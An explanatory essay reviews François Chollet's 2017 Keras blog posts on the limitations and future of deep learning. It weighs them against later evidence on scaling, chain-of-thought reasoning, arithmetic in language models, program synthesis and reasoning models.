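# François Chollet's 2017 Keras blog posts on the limitations and future of deep learning

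## The 2017 argument that deep learning generalizes only locally

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Engineers build a network of many layers, feed it examples, and adjust the numbers inside it step by step to reduce its error on those examples. Its use grew quickly after 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat earlier systems at recognizing objects in photographs. By 2017 deep learning had also changed speech recognition and machine translation. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher then at Google, had helped spread the method by creating Keras in 2015, an open-source library that lets programmers build and train a network in a few lines of code.

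In July 2017 Chollet published two linked posts on the Keras blog. *The limitations of deep learning* explains why he thought the method would stop well short of human intelligence, and *The future of deep learning* forecasts the program-like systems he expected to come next. Chollet's website dates them 17 and 18 July, though he signed both "May 2017". He had adapted them from the last chapter, chapter 9, of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design on which large language models rest, came out in June, but neither post mentions it. The most advanced design Chollet considers is the recurrent network, which works through a sequence by repeatedly applying one transformation. He says it has only "slightly less limitations" than ordinary networks.

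### A network as a piece of geometry

Chollet wrote for people who already knew how to train a neural network. Readers who don't can start with the first example in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which can be written as a vector, or list, of 784 numbers. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, 784 numbers specify a point in a 784-dimensional space, so each image is a point in that space. The network outputs a vector of ten numbers, one probability for each digit from 0 to 9.

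A layer turns one vector into another. The first layer of the digit network computes

output = relu(W·x + b)

where x is the incoming vector, W is a table of numbers, b is a further vector, and relu replaces every negative number with zero. In geometric terms, multiplying by W rotates, stretches or skews the space, adding b shifts it, and relu puts a bend in it. Without the bend, depth would be useless. Two layers would give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), and that is just a single layer with different numbers.

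The numbers in W and b are the weights, which store what the network has learned. They start out random. Training takes a batch of examples, computes the network's answers, measures how wrong they are (the "loss"), and changes the weights a little to make the loss smaller. Suppose one weight is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. If raising the weight to 0.35 increases the loss to 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 reduces the loss to 0.4, the weight should go down. Even this small network has about 400,000 weights, far too many to test one at a time. Gradient descent instead uses calculus to compute the slope of the loss with respect to all the weights together, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

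Gradient descent requires that a small change in a weight produce a small, predictable change in the loss, so every operation in the chain has to be continuous and have a slope. Relu has a corner at zero, but this does no harm in practice. The digit network, trained on 60,000 pictures, correctly classifies 97.8% of 10,000 unseen ones.

Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper made from a red sheet laid on a blue one. The ball is the raw data, each colour is a category, and the task is to smooth the ball out until the colours are separated. No single finger movement can do this, but a long series of simple movements can, and each layer of a network is one such movement. Mathematicians call the crumpled surface a manifold.

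### From smooth transformations to a limit

The first post takes this picture and draws a limit from it. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A deep network is a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. All it can do is carry points of one space, X, to points of another, Y.
2. Training fits this mapping point by point. It therefore needs two things: a continuous transformation from X to Y that training can find, and a "dense sampling" of examples, packed closely enough to pin the transformation down.
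3. Most programs fail to meet these conditions. Either no network of practical size does the program's job, or one exists and training cannot reach it, because the transformation is too complicated or the right data do not exist.
4. Adding layers and data changes none of this, and so can only "superficially palliate" the trouble.

Generalization depends heavily on how dense the training examples are. Between two neighbouring examples, the mapping's smoothness makes it reasonable to guess that the answer should lie somewhere near the answers on either side. Training does not determine what the mapping does far from every example. In a 2017 interview with TOPBOTS, an AI news site, Chollet said that a task therefore has to be very narrow, because nobody can collect enough examples to cover a broad one.

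Chollet's main example was software. He imagined a dataset of hundreds of thousands, even millions, of product descriptions written by product managers, each paired with the source code that a team of engineers wrote to meet it. He held that no deep network trained on this dataset could read a new description and produce the code. He argued that applying the scientific method, long-term planning and step-by-step data manipulation were also beyond deep learning.

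### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Step 3 combines two claims that need different evidence. One is about representation, or whether any setting of the weights would do the job, and the other is about learning, or whether gradient descent would find that setting from data that someone could realistically collect. Machine-learning researchers distinguished between these at the time. Eric Jang's *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* (2017) sorted research papers by which of the three properties in its title they improved. Expressivity is the range of functions a network can compute, trainability is how readily training finds a good one, and generalization is how well the result works on new inputs.

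Chollet writes in his post that the "more fundamental problem" is that networks are "very limited in what they can represent". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, reached similar conclusions but emphasized the difficulty of learning from the finite data that exist. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he grants that with infinite data a deep network could represent any finite, deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs.

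An experiment Marcus ran in 1997 shows that a network can fail to learn a function it is able to represent. He trained small three-layer networks on the simple function f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. They correctly copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed every time on odd numbers. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network answered 14 (1110). Every training example had ended in 0, so the examples fit the rule "always end in 0" as well as they fit copying. A network that copies its input is easy to write by hand, so representation was not the problem, and adding units and layers did not help. Marcus concedes that these networks were tiny and lacked later refinements, but he thought the lesson applied to later networks too and noted that Chollet's textbook makes much the same point.

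Chollet used sorting as an example, writing that even "learning a sorting algorithm" with a deep network is "tremendously difficult". His claim is about finding suitable weights, which do exist. A relu layer can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, since max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a), and the smaller in a similar way. Enough of these comparisons in a row will sort any list of a fixed length. Chollet later explained the difficulty to Lex Fridman on the *AI Podcast*, saying that a network has to learn the sorted version of one list after another, point by point, whereas a program of two nested loops can sort any list. His textbook's 2025 chapter on the future of AI adds that a network trained on lists of five numbers will still make occasional mistakes, and must be completely retrained on more data before it can sort lists of ten.

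In the same podcast conversation, Chollet took a softer position. He saw "no hard limitations" in principle on what a deep network can learn, provided the network is flexible enough and the examples are dense enough. But dense enough might mean ten thousand examples or many trillions. Read this way, the argument is that deep learning can need an impractically large number of examples to learn what a short explicit rule could express.

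### Local and extreme generalization

Two terms from the posts remained in use to describe how far a learner can get from its examples. *Local generalization* is the ability to handle new inputs only when they are close to the training data, while *extreme generalization* is the ability to handle new situations with little or no new data. Chollet thought deep networks generalized locally and people could generalize extremely, and he attributed the difference to abstraction. People, he argued, can use mental models of the world to predict what will happen, or combine familiar parts into something they have never seen, such as a horse wearing jeans.

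A network that had to learn the launch settings for a moon landing from experience would need thousands of trial launches, perhaps millions, to cover the space of possible settings. Engineers can work out the physics and succeed in one attempt or a few. Similarly, a network controlling a human body would need many thousands of fatal accidents to learn to cross a city without being run over, and it would have to relearn most of this in a new city. People can learn to avoid cars without dying because they can imagine the accident.

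Both of these are thought experiments, and the post reports no measurements. In the TOPBOTS interview, Chollet described something closer to a test that someone could run, an idea he got from Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious. The test would train a network on any number of captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Chollet predicted that if an examiner then chose a distortion that was not in the training set, the network would fail to read the letters, though people still could.

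Researchers had tested how well deep learning generalizes by the end of 2017, and Marcus collected several of their results. At Vicarious, a system that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the game slightly by shifting the height of the paddle or adding a wall in mid-screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answer questions about a passage of text, and found that inserting one irrelevant sentence into the passage cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%. These results are good evidence of a weakness in the systems of the day, but they cannot settle whether the weakness is inherent to deep learning, as Chollet argued.

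### The warning against anthropomorphizing

Chollet also claimed that networks do not understand their inputs, "at least not in any human sense". He argued that human understanding of pictures and words comes from having a body and living in the world. A network has only the labels that people attach to examples, and it builds from them a rough version of the concepts in those people's minds.

He worried that people overlook this limitation when deep learning succeeds. People readily attribute minds to things, so a rock with a smile drawn on it looks happy to them. Similarly, when a network writes a fitting caption for a photograph, they conclude that it understands the scene, and they are surprised when it writes an absurd caption for a slightly unusual photograph. He gave TOPBOTS the example of a sofa with a leopard-skin pattern, which an image classifier labels a leopard because it relies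 on texture, while a child who had never heard of leopards would still see a sofa.

Chollet's strongest evidence is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to fool a network. To make one, an attacker takes a photograph of a panda that the network classifies correctly, computes the slope of the network's "gibbon" score with respect to each pixel, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. Training performs the same slope calculation on the weights. The small changes add up across many thousands of pixels, and the network now classifies the picture as a gibbon, although it looks unchanged to a person. To Chollet, this showed how brittle the networks were and how little their mapping resembled human perception.

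### The claims that evidence can test

Whether a network "understands" depends partly on what one means by the word. Most of the first post's claims are easier to prove wrong than that one, and some are worded much more strongly than others.

| Subject | Chollet's wording | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a product description | "you could not train a deep learning model" to do it | Absolute, even with millions of examples |
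| Reasoning, planning, scientific method | "out of reach", "no matter how much data you throw at them" | Absolute, and covers "anything that requires reasoning" |
| Sorting | "tremendously difficult" to learn | Difficult, not impossible |
| Unfamiliar inputs | the mapping "quickly stops making sense if new inputs differ even slightly" | General, with no measure of "slightly" |
| A new city | the network "would have to relearn most of what it knows" | A matter of degree |
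| More layers and data | "can only superficially palliate some of these issues" | Allows some relief, rules out a cure |
| Programs in general | most "cannot be expressed as a continuous geometric morphing" | A majority of programs, not all |

The two claims also differ in scope, since Chollet limits the one about scale to "current deep learning techniques" but applies the one about reasoning to "deep learning models" without qualification. He describes the method's successes as depending on large amounts of data labelled by people, but he writes in the second post that his considerations apply equally to unsupervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning, and that where the labels come from is of no fundamental importance. His argument therefore also covers networks that learn from raw text.

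On 18 December 2017, five months after the posts, Chollet wrote that for most problems where deep learning had brought transformative improvement, naming vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus put the remark at the head of his paper and cited Chollet among leading figures who had begun to hint that deep learning was nearing a wall. The paper appeared on 2 January 2018, and its list of ten challenges started a public quarrel among researchers within 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Marcus thanks Chollet for comments on the draft, so the two critics were not wholly independent. Chollet's remark is also narrower than Marcus's use of it, because it concerns only the fields where deep learning had already made big gains.

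## The case that larger networks crossed the limits he set

While Chollet was arguing that more layers and data could only superficially ease the limitations of deep learning, other researchers were coming to think that networks mainly needed to be larger. By Chollet's estimate, language models have since grown by four or five orders of magnitude. By 2026 they were doing several things that Chollet had described as out of reach in 2017. It is hard to say how much of this was due to size, because the models had also begun to write out their reasoning and use tools.

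### The scaling view

The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the ...". Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that relies on its designers' knowledge. Sutton counted both learning and search among these general methods, so he was not arguing against the search-based systems Chollet hoped for.

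Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI quantified the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and measured the loss. It fell along a power law as they added weights, text or computation, so each tenfold increase cut the loss by about the same percentage. The law predicts a model's loss but not which abilities the model will have.

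OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss continued along the predicted curve. Surprisingly, it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It translated, unscrambled words and did some arithmetic this way. Chollet had said that each mapping needs a dense sampling of examples, but a handful seemed to be enough for GPT-3, at least for tasks that resemble something on the web.

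The essayist Gwern Branwen explained why this might happen in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In Branwen's account, a large network contains many competing sub-models, and the ones that memorize learn fastest. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space the addition algorithm would need, so a small network trained briefly will memorize. But the web contains far more sums than that. The memorizing sub-model has to keep growing with the data while the algorithm stays the same size, so predicting answers by addition eventually takes less space than memorizing them.

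In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls a consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing when it appeared, and judges that the scaling hypothesis had held up in the two years since. Chollet says belief in scale peaked in early 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. From 2024, laboratories also trained models to reason at length before answering, so later progress is a poor test of what size alone can do.

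### Why smoothness rules out so little

Chollet's argument starts from the fact that a network computes a continuous function. Such a function can still reproduce a program that tests whether a whole number is odd, even though the program's output jumps between 0 and 1 at every step. The function (1 − cos πx)/2 is smooth, and it equals 0 at every even whole number and 1 at every odd one. It takes other values in between, but these don't matter because the test applies only to whole numbers.

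The same trick works for text. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum input length of n can receive at most V + V² + … + Vⁿ different inputs, which is a finite number. If each input has its own point in space, with a gap around it, a function can output whatever the program would produce at that point, stay constant nearby, and vary smoothly between these regions. This function is continuous and agrees with the program on every possible input. Continuity alone therefore does not rule out any program on token sequences of bounded length, including sorting. A language model also ends with a discontinuous step in which it picks one token, so small errors in the scores have no effect as long as the right token still has the highest score.

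But this construction amounts to a lookup table, and the table for adding two 20-digit numbers would need nearly 10⁴⁰ entries. The argument therefore depends on the Keras post's other conditions, that a network must be of practical size and that training must be able to find it. Chollet more or less concedes this in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that one could to some extent embed discrete programs in a continuous manifold, just as one can fit a polynomial through any set of points given enough coefficients.

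### What written steps add

A Transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pass as a shallow circuit that grows wider with longer inputs but never deeper. It can therefore perform many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. The corresponding class of problems, TC⁰, covers what fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can compute if their size grows only polynomially with the input. Majority gates can count, so the class includes many problems, but following an arbitrary sequence of instructions appears to lie outside it.

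A model can get around the limit by writing out its working. Each token it writes becomes input to its next pass, so writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power this adds for an input of length n in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps | What an idealized Transformer can compute |
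|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Among other things, anything a finite-state machine can recognize |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs idealize the network slightly, and the gap between the first and third rows depends on a standard but unproved conjecture. If it holds, Chollet was right that a single pass of fixed depth cannot reproduce many programs, at least on long inputs. His claim does not hold for networks that write out their steps. But these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

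In one experiment, He and colleagues used a task like following cups in a shell game. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60, and the answer is their combined effect. Small Transformers that learned to write down the running result solved lists of every tested length, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased this written working, accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. Networks trained without working solved only short lists. Erasing the working of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights lowered their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in the working did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the working did.

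### Addition in a single pass

In 2025, Chollet gave adding numbers written as characters, such as 4357 + 8936, as an example of a program that networks fail to learn. The school method adds the digits from right to left.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
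| Thousands | 4 + 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading 1, giving 13293. A language model normally writes that 1 first, so it has to work out the carries before it writes any digits.

A network can add two numbers without going column by column. A column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and those in every column between add up to 9. In the example, the tens digits add up to 8, so the carry from the units stops there. The hundreds digits add up to 12, so the thousands column receives a carry. A network can check all these conditions at once, so longer numbers need more width but no more depth. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that Transformers of constant depth can add n-digit numbers, with a width that grows as n². When a language model gets a sum of moderate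 length wrong, the cause is therefore probably a failure to learn the method rather than a lack of depth.

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) tested this directly in *Don't Train It, Write It*. An AI coding agent wrote addition into two small language models by adding attention heads and neurons to their existing layers, without gradient descent. The agent could run the models only on numbers up to 12 digits long. In all ten sessions, the finished model scored 100% on a hidden test at every length up to 30 digits, without writing out intermediate steps. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the larger model by gradient descent on 25,600 examples from the same practice material. The fine-tuned model scored 91.5% on numbers up to 12 digits long, 13.0% from 13 to 20, and 0% from 21 to 30.

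The implants can still fail on a run of five to eight or more neighbouring columns that each add up to 9, which is rare in random numbers. The comparison is also limited, because more examples might have helped the fine-tuned model. Even so, it resembles Marcus's 1997 experiment in that a solution exists at that depth, but gradient descent on the available examples finds something else. The problem also occurs outside Transformers. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a Mamba network learned five-digit addition perfectly but showed little or no ability to add longer numbers when it answered directly.

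Much larger models make recognizable mistakes when adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. In most errors by the three named models, the model either lined up the columns wrongly or made a carrying mistake where a column adds up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake explain 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

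The carrying slips look largely independent. A model with a 1% chance of slipping at each borderline column will get through 20 of them about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Neither side's account fits this pattern very well. Chollet describes the network as interpolating between sums it has seen, but these are the errors of a model that follows the school method unreliably. Gwern expected that at sufficient scale the simplest sub-model would be arithmetic itself, but models far larger than GPT-3 still made these errors.

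### The 2017 examples in 2026

Chollet's most concrete prediction was that no network could learn to turn a product description into code. Claude Code, the agent in Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment, is a commercial product that turns written instructions into software. Each later session ran unattended on a cloud machine for up to 12 hours. Two of the tasks were deciding whether a walk ends where it began and evaluating a logical expression. For these, the agent's manual specified what to compute and how the answers would be scored, but gave no algorithm. The agent designed a circuit, simulated it, wrote the code to build it, measured the result and revised. In one of the host models, four of five sessions on the first task and three of five on the second finished in time, and the finished modules averaged 100.0% on the hidden test.

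These modules are smaller than a team's codebase, and the manual included general lessons from earlier sessions on other tasks. But few programmers have written a network's weights by hand, so the result is hard to attribute to a close match in the training data. The work also involved planning and experiment, which are both on the 2017 list too.

Mathematical proof is a stricter test of reasoning, because a nearly correct proof is still wrong. In a paper about failures at arithmetic, Bie and colleagues note that language models from Google and OpenAI have won medals at international mathematics competitions by writing proofs for new problems in algebra, geometry and analysis. Mathematicians have also used such models to find new lemmas, improve existing proofs and solve open problems. These results contradict Chollet's broad claim that "anything that requires reasoning" is out of reach no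 matter how much data a network gets. Even in models that reason at length or run code, which a defender could say are no longer plain deep learning, a trained network still determines what the model writes.

Sorting is less clear-cut. A network of fixed depth can in principle sort a list, because an item's place depends on how many items are smaller, and the network can count these for every item in parallel. A model that writes its answer one item at a time needs only to find the smallest item it has not yet written. Users of GPT-3 found that it could sort lists of integers with some prompts but did worse with others. Chollet's phrase "tremendously difficult" was a fair description of training a network to sort in 2017, and the arithmetic results suggest that networks still struggle with inputs longer than those in training. An agent that can run code avoids the problem by calling a sorting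 function.

### Chollet's reply in 2025

In the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet leaves out the codebase example and now calls sorting five numbers with a network "not impossible" given the right architecture, though still "an exercise in frustration". He keeps the central claim that most programs cannot be expressed as a continuous transformation, and builds a new criticism of language models around it.

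He describes such a model as a continuous, "interpolative" database, as he had already done in 2023 in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. According to the Transformer chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, the model stores both facts and millions of small "vector programs". One might turn "cat" into "cats", and another might rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. A prompt works like an address, and because the database is continuous, it can also return a blend of neighbouring entries. On this view, the examples in GPT-3's prompt only help it locate a program it already has, and the model cannot assemble a new program when none of the stored ones fits.

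This is difficult to refute, because nobody can list the stored programs. The longest version of the shell-game task has 60¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to store, but a model could solve it by fetching one program, "apply the next move", 128 times. Conceding this weakens Chollet's case considerably, because a database that can feed each result into its next lookup behaves like a computer. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that such a model can, in principle, solve every problem in P. Chollet treats reasoning during the test as a departure from classic deep learning, so his criticism now applies mainly to base models.

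His second complaint is that small changes in wording make the models fail. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with equal weights appeared so often in its training data. He also cites a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, but he writes that models quickly go wrong when the numbers are unfamiliar. In his view, companies just patch such failures one at a time, and employ more than 25,000 people full time to review them and supply better answers.

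The steel example concerns a model from 2022, and he gives no error rates for either puzzle. For addition, Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that improved accuracy significantly. The form of the numbers mattered more. GPT-5 did better when their length was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits digits into groups of three. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar oddity in a model at three stages of training. The model scored at least 96.8% when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits merely suggested a long carry. Some sensitivity to surface detail remains, though these results concern digits and are only weak evidence about the effect of rewording a question.

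Chollet also estimates that state-of-the-art language models add numbers with "about 70%" accuracy unless they run code, but he doesn't say how long the numbers are. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives comparable figures for models that answered with little or no reasoning, from 50.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 82.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same models did much better with full reasoning, which he leaves out of his estimate.

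| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, full reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

His last point is that scale has brought no progress on these faults. That is too strong for arithmetic, where Bie and colleagues found that bigger models generally did better, though all of them made many mistakes on long numbers. Chollet's 2017 wording, which allowed for partial improvement but not a solution, fits the evidence better. As late as July 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reported that most models could multiply three-digit numbers more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but even frontier models could not multiply five-digit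 numbers this way. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote 20-digit multiplication into a model of only 1.5 billion weights, which then answered without written working, so a lack of size can hardly be what stops the larger models.

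## The forecast of program-like models, and what came of it

In his second post, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet asked what kind of system could overcome the limits he had described in the first. He called his predictions speculative and said he didn't expect all of them to prove right. Several came true in some form, but mostly through large networks trained with gradient descent, the method he thought would not be enough.

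### How the system would work

Chollet started from the recurrent network, which runs in a loop that a programmer writes and the network cannot alter. He imagined giving networks many more programming primitives to use as needed: "if" branches, "while" loops, new variables, disk storage, sorting operators, and data structures such as lists and graphs. The models' geometric parts would supply intuition and pattern recognition, and their algorithmic parts reasoning, search and memory.

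His early example of such a hybrid system was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's policy network picks out promising moves, and its value network estimates who is winning. Both learned from data. A hand-written algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, uses their outputs to explore possible continuations, spending most of its time on the moves that look best. Chollet thought most of AlphaGo's intelligence lay in the part programmers had written, and he expected later systems to learn that part too.

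Gradient descent cannot build such a system alone, because replacing an "if" with a "while" is a discrete change with no slope to follow. Chollet's answer was program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often a set of input-output pairs. Gradient descent would still train the smooth parts of the system. For example, a program might have to turn [3, 1, 2] into [2, 4, 6] using four operations: sort, reverse, double every number, and drop the first number. No one-step program does this, but "sort, then double" does. It is one of 16 possible two-step programs, and it works on lists of any length.

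The last component Chollet described was a shared library. If the system kept rediscovering "sort, then double", it would save the pair as a single operation. A program that sorts, doubles and reverses would then take two steps instead of three, and the search would cover at most 5 + 25 = 30 programs instead of 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. He saw this reuse as a form of abstraction. He thought that a library built up over thousands of tasks would let the system assemble a model for a new task from very little data, which is what he meant by extreme generalization.

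### Program synthesis, and the miss on source code

In the second Keras post, Chollet expected "a wave of renewed interest in the next few years" in program synthesis. He was most hopeful about generating networks with algorithmic parts, which he thought would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". This prediction was his clearest mistake. By 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a language model further trained on public code, was writing short Python functions from English descriptions. Researchers had already built networks with algorithmic parts, such as DeepMind's differentiable neural computer (2016), which could read and write a separate memory, but none became a standard tool.

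The size of the search probably explains much of this. With 50 operations there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, ten-step programs, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Narrowing each step to three sensible options would leave only 59,049 programs. A language model can do this for source code because it can learn from the large amount that people have published. Nobody had a comparable collection of networks with algorithmic parts. Source code also already has loops, branches and data structures that ordinary computers can run, so there was less need to build them into a network.

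Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) combined a language model with the kind of search Chollet had described. A person supplies a scoring program and a rough first function. The model writes new versions of the function, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones go into the model's next prompt. FunSearch used this loop to find 512 points, no three in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis. The previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to whole programs and found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses.

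Researchers have also continued to work on program search without neural networks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a purely symbolic system that evolves programs for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from Chollet's test series. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural solver, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which uses different puzzles. This supports Chollet's view that the two approaches complement each other. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85% on a private set by the end of the 2026 competition.

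Chollet revised the forecast for the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, and some of the changes are revealing.

| Subject | 2017 post | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| When program synthesis will take off | "the next few years" | "the next few decades" |
| Generating source code directly | Less tractable and useful than generating networks with algorithmic parts | Chollet drops the comparison |
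| Networks that guide program search | A mention of "neural program synthesis", with no account of the guidance | A main route, with growing research "over the next 10 to 20 years" |
| Automatic design of networks | A section of its own | No section in the chapter |
| Shared library | Grows out of thousands of earlier tasks | Also open to every instance of the AI, permanently |

Chollet now argues that although each program is discrete, the space of useful programs may resemble a continuous manifold. A network trained on millions of successful searches could therefore learn where to search, much as a programmer has an intuition about how to start. FunSearch was already using a language model for this purpose.

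Chollet calls program synthesis "still very niche", which is true of systems that search a small custom language. But a coding agent that writes a program, runs it against tests and revises it is also searching for a program that meets a specification. If that counts as program synthesis, the field took off within a few years, and his 2017 horizon was more accurate than his longer one.

### Training, architecture and reuse

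Chollet wrote in 2017 that backpropagation in a fixed network "cannot be the method of choice" for future models, or at least not the whole story. Backpropagation computes the slopes that gradient descent follows, working backwards from the loss, so no layer can update until the slopes for the layers above it have been computed. DeepMind had recently proposed synthetic gradients, in which a small extra network predicts the slope for a layer so that the layer can update at once. The true slope is later used to train the predictor. Chollet expected more work of this kind, but it never displaced ordinary backpropagation. He acknowledges this in the 2025 edition, describing current models as "still parametric curves fitted to a dataset via gradient descent".

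He was closer to the mark in listing reinforcement learning among the ways to train systems that are not smooth from end to end. In its simplest form, a model writes an answer y, a checker gives it a score R, and training moves the weights in the direction

R × (slope of log p(y))

where p(y) is the probability the model gave to that answer. The slope comes from the network, which is smooth. R is only a number, so the checker can be a compiler, a proof checker or a set of unit tests. Laboratories train reasoning models with refinements of this method. Backpropagation is therefore no longer the whole story, but it still computes every change to the weights. Chollet himself credits the success of coding agents largely to such checkable rewards, according to Summify, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of talks.

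The forecast that machines would design networks held up at first. In 2016 two Google researchers, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, used reinforcement learning to train a network that generated designs for other networks, and tried 12,800 designs for recognizing small images. Google's EfficientNet (2019), a widely used image classifier, was based on a design found by automatic search. Chollet co-authored AutoKeras (2020), a library that automates the search for ordinary users. But language models still use the Transformer, which people designed. Training thousands of candidates is impractical when each one costs millions of dollars, and a single pretrained network now serves many tasks that would once have needed their own designs.

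Chollet also predicted that data preparation would be hard to automate, because it requires domain knowledge and an understanding of what the engineer wants, whereas tuning a network's settings is a simple search. Language models now write data-preparation scripts from a request in plain language, so this turned out to be one of the easier parts of the job to automate.

Chollet's most successful forecast was that models would be reused across tasks. He noted that a network trained on two loosely related jobs, such as translating English to German and French to Italian, does better at both. Pretrained language models take this much further. A laboratory trains one network on a vast range of text, and thousands of developers adapt it or prompt it. But Chollet had imagined them reusing separate parts from a library rather than a single large network.

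Some systems do build such a library. DreamCoder (2020) alternated between solving small programming tasks and looking for fragments its solutions shared, which it saved as new functions. It also trained a network to guide the next round of search. In one case it learned to sort a list using a function it had built earlier for finding the nth largest item. Voyager (2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing code. When a piece of code worked, Voyager stored it with a description and retrieved it for later tasks.

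Chollet is still trying to build the global library he described, which would be much larger than these. The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, is working on a system that adds each new abstraction it discovers to a growing library. He thinks language models cannot take the place of such a library because they are "entirely incapable" of composing the functions they have learned. He cites work by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, who found in 2023 that accuracy on long multiplication and logic puzzles fell steeply as the problems grew, which is a weaker result than total incapacity. The small Transformers that tracked a shell game over 128 moves composed functions reliably by writing down each result.

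### Whether a reasoning model is the hybrid he forecast

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and many can also write code, run it and read the result. This can reasonably be called the hybrid system Chollet forecast in 2017. The network supplies intuition about what to try, and the code supplies loops, branches, variables and storage. The model can test an idea and abandon it, so it is searching. Chollet counts even reasoning in plain language as a kind of search. In the 2025 edition he groups it with program synthesis under test-time adaptation, his term for reasoning, searching or learning while working on the test problem. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) had argued that deep learning needed something more. Two months later OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, which could be that addition.

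A recent example fits the hybrid description even better. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

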